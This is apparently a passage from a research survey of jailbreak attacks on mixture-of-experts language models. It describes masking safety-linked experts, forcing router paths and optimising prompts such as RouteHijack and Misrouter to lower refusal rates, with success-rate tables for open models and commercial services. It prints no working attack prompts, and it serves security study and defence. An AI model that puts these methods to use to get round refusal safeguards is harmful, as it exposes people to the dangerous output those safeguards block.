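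Yet Xu and colleagues call their method a "routing-aware jailbreak", and Fei and colleagues discuss routing attacks under the heading of jailbreaks. These descriptions are consistent with routing being a new attack surface. An attack surface is a part of a system that an attacker can influence, and a new one may be open only to old attacks. A website that adds a second search box has a larger attack surface, but SQL injection through that box is the same kind of attack as before.

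The argument against a separate class is that any prompt that turns a refusal into an answer must change hidden states, and the router's scores depend on those states. Every successful jailbreak of an MoE model is therefore likely to shift some routes, even if its writer knew nothing about routers. Someone could also build a prompt to change particular activations in a dense model, and few people would define a new attack class for each layer it targeted. On this view, the routing shift is one of many internal changes, and it gets attention because expert selections are easy to count.

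NVIDIA takes a similar position on the related question of when an AI model should get a CVE, the public identifier for a specific vulnerability. It concludes that an issue reported in one model is almost always an example of an attack class that applies to all models, rather than unique to that model. NVIDIA releases models itself, so it has an interest in fewer CVEs. It is also considering individual models, and a flaw shared by every MoE model could be a separate class without being unique to any of them.

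Fei and colleagues give some evidence for the contrary view when they describe routing and output as "inherently coupled". Changes to a prompt that make a harmful answer more likely can alter the routes, and holding the routes in place can make the harmful answer less likely. But this also counts against the view, because two goals that can conflict can't be the same goal. The router may be a separate but poor target, or it may be a good target only because it is an easy way to influence the output, and the coupling alone doesn't show which.

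### SQL injection and cross-site request forgery

Ordinary security has two attacks that can do the same damage but are clearly distinct. Suppose an attacker wants to change the email address on someone else's account. One way is SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database, and many build a command by joining fixed text to whatever the user typed. MITRE's *CWE-89* explains that if the program doesn't neutralise special characters, the database can interpret part of the user's input as a command. The attacker types text that ends the intended command and adds another.

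The other way is cross-site request forgery, in which the victim's own browser sends the request and the site accepts it as genuine. The request contains no stray commands, and the database processes it normally.

Both attacks can be described as confused deputies, and both can leave the same wrong address in the same record. The reasons for keeping them apart suggest four criteria for deciding whether expert steering is a separate attack class:

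1. The attack needs a component that dense models lack.
2. The routing shift causes the harmful answer and does not merely accompany it.
3. Targeting the router achieves something that targeting the output does not.
4. The remedy differs from the remedy for ordinary jailbreaks.

Some attack classes depend on a particular component. SQL injection needs a program that builds database commands out of user input, and request forgery needs a browser that sends login data automatically. Without that component, the attack can't happen, however insecure the rest of the system is. If a prompt designed to steer a router worked just as well on a dense model with similar training, the router could not be essential to its success. This comparison is difficult because models with and without a router rarely match in every other respect. For example, a company may have trained one more thoroughly to refuse.

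An attack can pass through a component that isn't its cause. A forged request that changes an email address also reaches the database, but the flaw isn't in the database. MITRE's *CWE-352* classifies request forgery as a composite, meaning that several weaknesses must be present together and that removing any one eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. The required weaknesses include CWE-441 and a failure to check where a request came from.

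The equivalent for a router is to intervene on the routes. If researchers restore the original routes without changing the prompt and the harmful answer disappears, the shift in routing was necessary for that answer. The shift was sufficient if imposing only the new routes makes the original prompt produce a harmful answer. Counting which experts were active shows neither, for the same reason that the image experts in Kimi-VL could look specialised and turn out to matter little. Interventions also need care, because forcing a model to use unfamiliar routes may damage its answers in ways unrelated to refusal.

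One reason to treat expert steering as a separate attack class would be that it gives an attacker an advantage other jailbreaks don't. Cross-site request forgery and SQL injection each have such an advantage over the other. Request forgery works even on a site that handles every database command correctly, though the attacker can do only what the victim is allowed to do. SQL injection doesn't need a logged-in victim, and a single command can return every user's records. For expert steering, the advantage might be a higher success rate, better transfer to models the attacker can't inspect, or success against a defence that stops other jailbreaks.

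Unless steering the router has some advantage over existing attacks, "router steering" would be just another name for results that attackers could already get. A fair comparison has to give both methods the same access, effort and judge, and it needs a strong baseline. If older automated attacks fail on MoE models because they were designed for dense ones, as Xu and colleagues argue, beating them may show only that they need adapting. Handwritten jailbreaks don't have that problem, so they are an important comparison too.

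The **remedy** matters most to defenders, who use a catalogue to decide what to fix. The standard remedy for SQL injection is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the input can't become part of the command. It doesn't stop a forged request, whose input is ordinary. The usual remedy for forged requests is an unpredictable value that the site puts in each form and checks when the form comes back. A malicious page can't supply the value, but an attacker who fills in the genuine form can, so the check doesn't prevent SQL injection.

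Sorting by remedy can also group attacks that have different causes. Mellafe Zuvic examines three common toolkits for building agents that can make payments. All three limit which tools an agent may call, but none checks by default whether the particular amount or account in a call is authorised. Mellafe Zuvic proposes making this check outside the model. In one test, the standard toolkits carried out a payout to an attacker's account, and the check blocked the identical call. The check works the same way whether a malicious email or a hidden flaw in the model's weights produced the call. Someone defending the payment system can therefore treat the two attacks as the same problem, although they remain separate problems for someone trying to repair the model.

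The criteria can give different answers, and CWE handles such cases by listing one weakness as a variant of another. For example, SQL injection through Hibernate, a software library that lets programs work with databases, has its own entry, CWE-564. MITRE files it as a variant of SQL injection because the technology is more specific but the flaw is the same. Expert steering could turn out to be a variant of jailbreaking in the same way, if it depends on the router and the routing shift causes the harmful answer, but the same remedies work as for any jailbreak. If the shift doesn't cause the answer, the attack is an ordinary jailbreak rather than a variant, even if someone recorded the routes. Expert steering would have to meet all four criteria to count as a separate class.

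## Where refusal sits among the experts, and what the router responds to

Changing the routes can cause a harmful answer only if refusal depends on which experts process the text. Researchers have mostly tested for this dependence by intervening inside models. A prompt could exploit it only by changing something the router responds to, and researchers have studied what the router responds to by comparing the routes of different texts.

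### Switching experts off

Most of these studies begin by looking for safety-linked experts, which are active more often when a model refuses a harmful request than when it complies. In *SAFEX* (2025), researchers from Shenzhen University and ByteDance identified and masked small groups of these experts in four models, then measured how often the models refused harmful requests from several public test sets. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts across its layers, refused 93.6% of the requests with all experts available and 71.6% with 12 masked, a drop of 22 percentage points. Masking five experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, five in DeepSeek-MoE and two in Mixtral lowered their refusal rates by 19.6 to 22.4 points.

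It mattered which experts the researchers masked, since masking 15 less carefully selected experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered refusals by only 7 points. But they didn't compare their choices with randomly selected experts or name the judge they used to identify refusals.

The masked Qwen3 model still refused seven requests in ten. Rewriting the same requests as jailbreaks reduced refusals more than masking did, to 45.2%, even with every expert available. Jailbreaks lowered refusals by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points in the dense Qwen3-32B, and the researchers concluded that MoE models are more fragile. But the difference may have other causes. The dense model uses about ten times as many parameters for each token, and the jailbreaks weren't designed to affect a router.

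te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *Large Language Lobotomy*, report a larger effect from masking many more experts. They tested eight open models on 320 harmful prompts, half from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and half from a set of their own. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers, and the researchers then removed by hand any "harmful" answer that was only repeated random words or characters. The average attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 70.4%.

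According to the paper's introduction, under 20% of the safety-linked experts were disabled, but its results table gives an average of 19.5% of all experts, or 40.8% of the safety-linked ones. The method disabled nearly half of the experts in Mixtral and about 700 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 12 in *SAFEX*. These numbers make it hard to say that refusal depends on only a few experts.

The researchers also allowed many attempts at each request when measuring the 70.4% success rate. They kept disabling experts until the model complied or its output became incoherent. When they instead disabled 40% of the safety-linked experts for every request, the average success rate was 24.8%. Disabling 20% gave a slightly higher rate, 27.5%, partly because some models produced nonsense at 40%.

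Still, the choice of experts clearly mattered. When te Lintelo and colleagues masked equal numbers of randomly chosen experts, average success was only 16.9%, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B it was 3.1%, compared with 67.2% for the selected experts. Scores on five ordinary language tests fell by 3.5 points on average, so the masked models kept most of their general ability.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, interfered with the routers of whole layers, sending tokens to experts the routers would not have selected. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, interfering with five routers raised the attack success rate on JailbreakBench, another public set of harmful requests, from 0.15 to 0.79, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. A more thorough search for unsafe routes reached an average success rate of 0.90 across four models. Because the researchers searched for the most damaging routes,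 these figures don't measure the effect of a typical disturbance. The most important routers were in the early layers of Mixtral but were spread across the first, middle and last layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Refusal also depends on parts smaller than an expert. *GateBreaker*, by Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, disabled individual neurons, including some in shared experts, which the router doesn't control. When te Lintelo and colleagues ran that method on their own 320 prompts, its average success rate was 64.3%.

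### Busy experts are not always important ones

Many of these methods choose experts by how often they are active. The image experts in Kimi-VL showed that this can mislead, and Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, found the same problem with refusal. They masked equal numbers of experts chosen in two ways. One method picked experts that were more active on harmful prompts than on benign ones. The other picked experts whose router settings influenced the model's predictions more on harmful prompts than on benign ones. They labelled the responses to 100 separate harmful prompts by hand.

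In OLMoE, masking 21 influential experts cut refusals from 34 to 9, while masking 21 of the more active experts from the same layers raised them to 44. An expert can therefore be unusually active on harmful prompts without making the model refuse them.

In the other four models, masking influential experts cut refusals by at most 9 to 23 out of 100 prompts, depending on the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B went from 94 refusals to 74 with 57 experts masked. Masking ten of its more active experts removed only four refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the 22-point drop that *SAFEX* reports for 12 experts. The difference suggests that the result depends heavily on how researchers choose the experts, though it isn't a failed replication, because the two studies used different prompts and different measures of activity.

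Siddiky and colleagues found no incoherent or off-topic responses in any of these tests. OLMoE gave substantive answers to the requests it stopped refusing, so some of the effect of masking is real.

### How many of the answers are usable

Other studies have counted many answers that would be useless to an attacker. In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reran *SAFEX* and SteerMoE on five models: DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B, OLMoE, GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-3.5-MoE. SteerMoE, by Fayyaz and colleagues, compares expert activity on safe and unsafe text, then forces the experts linked to a behaviour on or off while the model runs. The harmful requests came from two public sets, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct.

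The researchers scored every answer by three increasingly strict standards. The first counted any answer that a standard classifier labelled harmful. The second also required readable text, without garbling or endless repetition. The third also required a score of at least four out of five from GPT-4o for being specific and on topic. The table includes GCG, an automated prompt attack that predates the recent work on routers, and RASET, the researchers' own method, which retrains a few experts.

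| Method | Judged harmful | Harmful and readable | Harmful, readable, specific and on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerMoE | 47.1% | 26.6% | 12.9% |
| SAFEX | 28.9% | 12.4% | 6.6% |
| GCG | 12.5% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| RASET | 78.6% | 74.0% | 50.5% |

Under the strictest standard, SteerMoE and *SAFEX* lose about three quarters of their successes. For example, one model with altered routing didn't refuse a request for instructions to make a weapon, but explained how to make a flour bomb instead. Altering the routes also damaged the models more generally. Their average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.9% to 59.0% with SteerMoE and to 45.4% with *SAFEX*.

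The strict standard makes Zhang and colleagues' own method look much better than the others, which gave them an interest in the result, but there is independent reason to prefer it to the looser ones. Three of the researchers labelled 150 answers by hand, and the strict standard matched their majority verdict 94.7% of the time. Without the requirement for specific, on-topic answers, agreement fell to 76.7%, mostly because the looser standard counted failed answers as harmful. The drop within each row of the table is more trustworthy than the ranking of the methods, because the researchers tuned only their own method for these models.

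The 70.4% from *Large Language Lobotomy* may be too high for the same reason. Its manual check removed strings of random words, but a fluent answer to the wrong question would have passed.

### Why masking doesn't show that a prompt misled the router

Masking shows that an otherwise intact model refuses less often without certain experts. It doesn't show that anyone tricked the router, since the request stays the same and the router scores the experts as usual before somebody overrides the result. Te Lintelo and colleagues assume an attacker with internal access, who doesn't need a deputy to act on their behalf.

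The results of *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* come closer to meeting the second criterion for a separate attack class, which is that the change in routing causes the harmful answer. Jiang and colleagues left the prompts unchanged and imposed new routes, which were enough to produce harmful answers. But there may be no prompt that would make the router select those routes, so input-only steering needs separate evidence.

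Masking an expert also makes the next-ranked one take its place, which changes the layer's output and the hidden states that later routers receive. This may be why disabling more experts doesn't steadily weaken refusal. According to te Lintelo and colleagues, a model might answer a harmful request with 10% of its experts disabled, respond safely with 15% disabled and produce nonsense with 20% disabled.

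### Three tests of what the router responds to

One might expect an MoE model to send harmful requests to special refusal experts. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by comparing routes in three situations. For each layer, they added up the router's weights over all the tokens in question and took the eight experts with the highest totals. They then counted how many of the eight two texts had in common. If $K_l(x)$ is the set of eight for text $x$ in layer $l$, and the model has $L$ layers, the overlap is

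$$\mathrm{Overlap}(x, x') = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \bigl|K_l(x) \cap K_l(x')\bigr|$$

An overlap of 8 means the two texts relied on the same main experts in every layer. In a layer of 128 experts, two random sets of eight would share 0.5 experts on average. The researchers also calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the weights of all the experts. It is zero when the weights are identical and rises as they differ more.

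In the first test, the researchers fed three models the same harmful prompt twice, followed once by a refusal and once by a compliant answer. For comparison, they measured how much routing differed between refusals of different harmful prompts.

The second test used harmless coding and translation tasks. The researchers ran each task with and without an added instruction that made the model refuse. They then compared coding with translation, with the instruction in both.

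For the third test, they rewrote harmful prompts as benign ones with the same sentence structure and, as far as possible, the same topic. For example, a prompt about how to destroy a family's happiness became one about how to create it.

| Test | Texts compared | Shared experts out of 8 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal and compliance after the same harmful prompt | 7.18 to 7.92 | 0.005 to 0.043 |
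| 1 | Refusals of different harmful prompts | 5.34 to 6.71 | 0.031 to 0.349 |
| 2 | Coding task with and without the instruction to refuse | 7.04 | 0.010 |
| 2 | Translation task with and without the instruction to refuse | 7.68 | 0.035 |
| 2 | Coding and translation, both with the instruction to refuse | 2.93 | 0.338 |
| 3 | Harmful prompt and its benign twin | not given | 0.101 |
| 3 | Two different harmful prompts | not given | 0.236 |
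| 3 | Two different benign prompts | not given | 0.228 |

In all three tests, routing changes much more with the topic than with whether the model refuses or whether the request is harmful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the router's main role is to select which experts process a topic, and that refusal may happen inside the experts that would have handled the topic anyway.

The tests are less conclusive about whether routing plays any part in refusal. In the first test, the prompt's routing was bound to be identical in both versions, because they differed only in the answer and attention covers only earlier tokens. The test therefore shows that writing a refusal doesn't require special experts, but not whether the prompt's routing affected the model's tendency to refuse. In the second, the model refused a coding task because it was instructed to, which may not involve the same process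 as a refusal that comes from safety training.

The third test comes closest to the question, and intent had a noticeable effect in it. The divergence between harmful prompts and their benign twins was 43% of the divergence between unrelated harmful prompts. However, the paper lists only seven pairs, and some of them change more than intent. In one, a question about breaking into someone's marriage became one about courtship. Part of the 0.101 divergence may therefore come from topic.

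### Differences at the last token

Adding up weights over many tokens can hide a change that affects only a few of them, and the experiments in *Large Language Lobotomy* suggest that this may matter. Te Lintelo and colleagues also paired harmful prompts with benign twins and found that the first tokens of each pair took nearly the same routes. The routes differed most at the last token, often a question mark, even though it was the same in both prompts. By then, attention had brought in information from the rest of the sentence.

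The researchers trained a small classifier to tell harmful prompts from benign ones using only the lists of selected experts. Its accuracy averaged 93.2% on prompts it hadn't been trained on, so expert selections carry information that helps separate the two kinds of prompt.

That information could still be about topic. One of the pairs asks how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, which differ in subject as well as in harmfulness. Harmful requests tend to concern weapons, drugs and fraud, so a router that responded only to topic would still send many of them to different experts than ordinary requests. The classifier's success is therefore compatible with the RASET tests. Both results suggest that changing a prompt's apparent topic would affect the routes more than disguising its intent.

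The model uses the last token of the prompt to produce the first word of the answer. A change in routing at that token could therefore be small by the RASET overlap measure and still affect whether the answer begins as a refusal.

### Forcing text onto another route

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested what routes do by forcing Qwen3-30B-A3B to use them. They relied on earlier research showing that the same token takes different routes in different roles. For example, a colon in Python code takes a different route from a colon in a clock time.

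When the researchers forced colons in code onto the clock-time route, the model stopped writing code and wrote strings of digits. Digits rose from 8.7% to 79.2% of the output, compared with 1.8% when the researchers forced a random route. Forcing a route associated with a topic had much less effect. Neutral English prompts forced onto a religion route made religious words about seven times as likely as a random route did, but the combined probability of those words was still only 0.83%, and the text hardly changed.

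The researchers think the difference arises as the model writes. A digit makes further digits more likely, so a small intervention can start a run of digits that continues on its own. Forcing the route for only the first token raised the share of digits to 21%, and forcing it for the first four tokens raised the share to 60%. Religious words don't seem to make further religious words more likely in the same way.

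Athmaram and colleagues didn't test refusal. It may behave more like a format than a topic, since the first few words of an answer tend to determine whether the rest complies. If so, briefly changing the routing at the start of the answer could have a lasting effect.

These interventions gave the forced expert about 96% of the weight in its layer, whereas the top expert normally receives about 42%. At 42%, the religion experts still made religious words more likely, but at 12.5%, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, forcing the religion route had no effect. A prompt that only adds a new expert to the selected set, with a small weight, may change very little.

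### Retraining a few experts

Zhang and colleagues used the RASET method to test the idea that refusal happens inside the experts. They retrained five to eight experts in each model and left the router's parameters unchanged. This altered refusal but left routing largely the same. On harmful prompts, 5.66 of 8 experts were shared before and after retraining, compared with about 7 on benign prompts.

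An overlap of 5.66 means that nearly 30% of the main experts were different after retraining, against about 12% on benign prompts. Zhang and colleagues call the variation marginal compared with a change of topic, and coding and translation did share only 2.93 experts. But in the first of the three routing tests, refusals of two different harmful prompts shared between 5.34 and 6.71 experts. By that standard, retraining changed the routes for a single prompt about as much as replacing it with another harmful prompt would have.

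This comparison is rough because the before-and-after figure averages over individual tokens, while the routing tests add up the weights over all tokens before choosing the top eight. Adding them up first can make routes look more alike. On the other measure, the retrained models had a divergence of 0.081 on harmful prompts, well below the 0.338 for a change from coding to translation. The shift was also similar in size to the natural variation in each model's routing, which makes it unremarkable but not necessarily negligible.

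The researchers never adjusted the routers, so the shift must have come from the retrained experts, which changed the hidden states that later routers received. The new routes could have helped produce the harmful answers or could have been a side effect. Restoring the original routes while keeping the retrained experts would be one way to find out. The closest evidence is that RASET still worked, though less often, against SafeMoE, a defence that discourages routing changes during retraining. This suggests that most of the effect came from inside the experts.

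### Refusal outside the experts

Attention and the hidden state carried over from earlier layers may also contribute to refusal. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tried to measure how much of refusal comes from the experts. They started from the finding that in dense models, the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts differ on average in a consistent direction, and that shifting the hidden states against that direction while the model runs stops it from refusing.

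They applied this full steering to GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE, with and without system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a user's request. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers to 100 JailbreakBench requests. Full steering produced attack success rates of 66% to 94%. The researchers then replaced the direction with one calculated from the output of a single expert. Neither method overrides the router's selections.

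On average, steering with a single expert reached 78% of the success rate of full steering when the researchers could choose the best expert from any layer. It reached 54% when they had to use the layer and token position that worked best for full steering. Individual experts therefore carry much of the information that separates refusal from compliance, but the best layer and position for steering the whole hidden state aren't necessarily the best for steering one expert.

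The results behind these averages varied widely. With a free choice of location, they ranged from 27% to 112% depending on the model and system prompt, and with a fixed location they ranged from 1% to 100%. The averages also include requests the models would have answered without steering. OLMoE with no system prompt answered 64% of the harmful requests without steering and 90% under full steering, so doing nothing would have "recovered" 71% of the full-steering rate. Subtracting the unsteered rate in each case lowers the averages from 78% and 54% to about 73% and 45%. In Mixtral, a single expert at the fixed location had no effect.

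Steering through the experts at a fixed location recovered 76% of the effect without a system prompt, but 46% with a safety-related one. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts carry refusal learned in training, while attention carries refusal that follows from instructions in the text, though they didn't test attention separately. If they're right, changing the experts alone would leave part of the refusal mechanism in place, especially in products with a careful system prompt.

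The researchers also checked whether routing statistics could pick out the best experts to steer. Experts whose activity differed greatly between harmful and harmless prompts worked significantly better than random ones only in GPT-OSS. In Mixtral with a safety-related system prompt, the random experts did better on average. The correlation between an expert's difference in activity and its usefulness for steering was weak in every model and changed sign from case to case.

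One explanation builds on *SAFEX*, which divides safety-linked experts into those that respond to harmful content and those that help produce a refusal. Routing counts may mainly find the first kind. The counts may also be less informative than they appear. In GPT-OSS, the four experts selected for a token receive about 15% of the router's total probability, while an even split across all 32 experts would give them 12.5%. The highest-ranked expert therefore has only a slight lead over the others, and its rank is weak evidence of its role.

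### When an operator runs fewer experts

Refusal can also weaken when nobody is trying to steer the router. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran nine models with a fixed number of experts for every token, about two thirds of the usual number. The 18.4-point increase that *SafeStart* reports for Qwen1.5-MoE was the largest. OLMoE rose by 9.5 points and DeepSeek-V2-Lite by 6.6, and no other model had a significant increase.

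All three increases came from harmful requests inside a jailbreak that told the model not to refuse, so the user was still attacking the model. On plain harmful requests, the changes across the seven models in the main comparison ranged from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 3.4. Running fewer experts doesn't weaken refusal in every model, since Qwen3-30B-A3B and Moonlight answered fewer harmful requests when they ran fewer experts, even under the jailbreak.

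General damage doesn't explain the increases either. MMLU scores fell by less than two points in the affected models. A compressed version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet its attack success rate fell by 8.5 points.

Most of the change happened at the beginning of the answer. Of the 101 Qwen1.5-MoE answers that became harmful, 92 differed from the original answer at the first token. Running fewer experts only while the model processed the prompt and produced that token, then returning to the full number, reproduced 91% of the increase in harmful answers in Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% in OLMoE. The researchers' repair therefore keeps all the experts running through the first token. These results fit the idea that refusal behaves like a format, which the first few words can establish or prevent.

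The reduction also shifted the hidden state at the prompt's last token towards the side associated with harmless requests, along the same kind of direction that Marbut and colleagues used for steering. Undoing this shift removed 97% of the increase in compliant first tokens in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE. Changing the experts can therefore weaken refusal of a harmful request by making the hidden state passed to the rest of the model more like that of a harmless request.

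It may not matter much which experts are missing. None of the three affected models rescales the weights of its selected experts, so running fewer of them also reduces their combined contribution to the hidden state. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Reducing the weight alone raised harmful compliance in all three models, while removing experts and restoring the lost weight raised it only in Qwen1.5-MoE. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, then, refusal weakened because the routed experts as a group contributed less, not because the model had lost particular experts it needed to refuse.

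## What happens when a prompt is built to change the routing

Two studies from May 2026 tested whether a prompt alone can exploit the router. Xu and colleagues tried their attack, RouteHijack, on seven open MoE models. Fei and colleagues tried theirs, Misrouter, on six open models and six commercial services. Both groups optimised prompts on open models, partly to change the routing, then sent them as ordinary text.

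Their prompts also targeted the words of the answer, so a high success rate doesn't show that the change in routing caused the harmful answers. Better evidence comes from tests in which the researchers removed one target, and from measurements of how far the routes moved.

### What each of RouteHijack's targets contributes

Xu and colleagues tested RouteHijack on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Llama Guard 3 classified the answers, and a second classifier and human reviewers settled the unclear cases. RouteHijack succeeded 69.3% of the time on average, compared with 7.1% for the unaltered requests and 21.9% for GCG, an older automated attack that targets only the output. The last column of the table shows how RouteHijack changed the router's scores for safety-linked experts at the end of the prompt.

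| Model | No attack | GCG | RouteHijack | RouteHijack without its output target | Change in scores of safety-linked experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 30.3% | −65.70% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 3.2% | 6.2% | 34.7% | 17.6% | −7.29% |
| Mixtral | 14.6% | 32.3% | 75.1% | 29.6% | −30.70% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4.2% | 21.1% | 87.2% | 47.8% | −31.25% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 19.8% | 78.6% | 89.1% | 40.9% | −30.54% |
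| Hunyuan-A13B | 2.6% | 8.0% | 72.2% | 17.8% | +4.64% |
| Pangu-Pro-MoE | 5.2% | 7.4% | 55.9% | 19.6% | −40.39% |
| Average | 7.1% | 21.9% | 69.3% | 29.1% | −28.75% |

Without the output target, average success fell to 29.1%, which removed nearly two thirds of the attack's advantage over an unaltered request but was still four times the unaltered request's rate. Prompts built to change only the routing do weaken refusal, although some of the increase could come from adding any unusual text, since no comparison condition used a random phrase.

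Xu and colleagues don't report the opposite test, which would use the output target alone. GCG's results can't replace that test, because GCG pushes the model towards a particular compliant opening, whereas RouteHijack's output target only discourages refusals. So it is unclear how much of the 69.3% the output target could have achieved on its own.

A different comparison is stronger evidence that routing matters. When the researchers kept the same output target but aimed the prompts at a less carefully chosen set of experts, average success was 30.5%. On Qwen1.5-MoE, it was 29.4%, compared with 87.2% for the better-chosen set, a difference that came from the choice of experts.

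Even this doesn't prove that the experts themselves produced the harmful answers. Xu and colleagues chose their experts by comparing refusals with compliant answers, so a prompt that raises or lowers those experts' scores may do so by making the hidden state resemble that of a model about to comply. The model might then comply even if the router kept selecting the same experts. If so, the router's scores help an attacker measure how close the model is to complying, and the change of experts is a by-product.

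The comparison with masking also suggests that routing isn't the whole explanation. If it were, direct control of the experts should work at least as well as a prompt that can only nudge the scores. But when Xu and colleagues ran *SAFEX* and SteerMoE, which use direct control, the average success rates were 33.3% and 17.0%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the methods target different experts and, according to the researchers, direct control often reduced the answers to gibberish.

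Prompts aimed at routing can also degrade a model's answers. When Xu and colleagues dropped one part of the routing target, the success rate fell to 7.1%, and in six of the seven models more than half of the answers were disordered or unrelated to the request.

### When routing follows compliance

Xu and colleagues measured the routing shift at two stages. They took the first measurement, shown in the table, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Scores for the targeted safety-linked experts fell by 28.75% on average, while scores for the targeted under-aligned experts rose by 28.51%. These scores precede top-$k$ selection, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean the router dropped an expert.

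In the second measurement, which covered the whole answer, the models selected the safety-linked experts 23.44% less often and the under-aligned experts 22.87% more often. The researchers take this as a sign that the initial shift persisted, but almost any successful jailbreak would produce the same pattern. Safety-linked experts are by definition more active in refusals, so a model that switches from refusing to complying will tend to use them less, whatever made it switch.

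The shift at the last prompt token happens before the answer, so the answer can't have caused it. But the size of the shift is a poor predictor of the attack's success. Scores fell further in Pangu-Pro-MoE than in Mixtral, yet the attack succeeded 55.9% of the time on Pangu-Pro-MoE and 75.1% on Mixtral. Across the seven models, the correlation between the size of the fall and the success rate is only about 0.25, and it becomes slightly negative without Phi-3.5-MoE. Seven models are too few to establish whether the two are related, and a 30% fall may mean more in one architecture than in another.

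Hunyuan-A13B fits a routing explanation least well. At the last prompt token, its scores for safety-linked experts rose by 4.64%, although the attack was meant to lower them, yet 72.2% of the attacks succeeded. The routing shifted in the intended direction only during the answer, when the model selected safety-linked experts 6.90% less often and under-aligned experts 10.64% more often.

Xu and colleagues call this a delayed routing shift. They suggest that the output target kept the model from opening with a refusal, and that once it had written a compliant opening, later tokens moved towards different experts. If so, the model began to comply before its routing changed. Attention would explain this, because it lets the opening affect how later tokens are routed.

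Hunyuan also depended on the output target more than any other model, losing 54.4 points without it. Routing could still play a role, though. Prompts without the output target still succeeded 17.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% for unaltered requests. The 4.64% rise is also a total over many experts, which could hide a large fall in a few important ones.

### Prompts that moved the routes most succeeded least

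Fei and colleagues tested each target separately on Qwen1.5-MoE. They scored each prompt by how closely its routing matched the pattern they wanted, with lower scores for closer matches. Unaltered requests from AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests, scored 3.95. The table compares their optimised prompts with FFA, Jailbroken and WildPrompt, three published jailbreaks that weren't designed to change routing.

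| Prompt | Routing score (lower is closer to the target) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Routing target only | 3.52 | 36.0% |
| Output target only | 3.91 | 76.0% |
| Both targets (Misrouter) | 3.78 | 96.0% |
| FFA | 3.70 | 52.0% |
| Jailbroken | 3.47 | 40.0% |
| WildPrompt | 3.47 | 64.0% |

Of the three kinds of optimised prompt, those aimed only at routing changed the routes most and succeeded least often. Prompts aimed only at the output hardly changed the routes but succeeded more than twice as often. Jailbroken and WildPrompt prompts changed the routes even more than the routing-only prompts, although they were not optimised to do so, and both succeeded less often than the output-only prompts. The optimised prompts ranked in the same order under StrongREJECT: 21.7% for routing, 63.3% for output and 80.0% for both.

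Fei and colleagues suggest that the handwritten jailbreaks happen to steer the model towards less guarded experts. But these jailbreaks also surround the request with a lot of other text. If the routing score averages over the whole prompt, much of the shift in the score may come from that text rather than from a change in how the model processes the request.

Adding the routing target to the output target raised success from 76.0% to 96.0%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 50 requests, so the gain would be ten more successes. A simpler way of combining the two targets reached 88.0%, so the gain also depends on how the researchers combined them.

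The Misrouter paper also reports a test that masks the experts Misrouter steers away from and leaves the AdvBench requests unchanged. Qwen1.5-MoE refused only 12.0% of these requests, and 62.0% of its answers counted as harmful. So in this model, forcing a change of experts is enough to produce many harmful answers. A prompt aimed only at routing produced 36.0% harmful answers, perhaps because a prompt can only push the routing scores towards a pattern that masking imposes completely. But the masking result doesn't show that Misrouter's prompts work in the same way.

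The advantage of targeting the router was smaller across all six open models. Misrouter's output target closely resembles GCG's, so comparing the two gives a fairly clean estimate of what the routing target adds. Average success rose from 31.0% with GCG to 43.0% with Misrouter on AdvBench, and from 28.9% to 37.8% on StrongREJECT. WildPrompt, the best of the handwritten jailbreaks, averaged 37.3% on AdvBench and 34.2% on StrongREJECT. On Mixtral, all three handwritten jailbreaks had AdvBench success rates between 66% and 78%, compared with 22% for Misrouter.

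These gains are far below those that Xu and colleagues report. Both groups tested the same five open models with requests from StrongREJECT, using Llama Guard 3 as the main judge. RouteHijack beat GCG by an average of 43.7 points, while Misrouter beat it by 8.3. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, RouteHijack succeeded 70.6% of the time and Misrouter 5.0%.

GCG itself also performed very differently in the two studies, succeeding on 21.1% of requests to Qwen1.5-MoE in one and 63.3% in the other. Differences in set-up can evidently change the results by more than the routing target does in Misrouter. Part of RouteHijack's larger lead may come from its different output target or a weak run of GCG, rather than from targeting the routing.

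### Transfer to commercial services

Fei and colleagues then sent prompts prepared on open models to commercial services from the same developers. They report that routing-aware attacks raised average success from 20.8% to 39.7%. The 39.7% comes from applying Misrouter to prompts already disguised with FFA. The 20.8% is the mean of four existing attacks, including GCG, which lowers the mean because it almost never worked on these services.

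FFA alone already did much better than that mean. Comparing it with the combined attack gives a fairer idea of what Misrouter adds:

| Service | AdvBench, FFA alone | AdvBench, FFA with Misrouter | StrongREJECT, FFA alone | StrongREJECT, FFA with Misrouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.0% | 18.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.0% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
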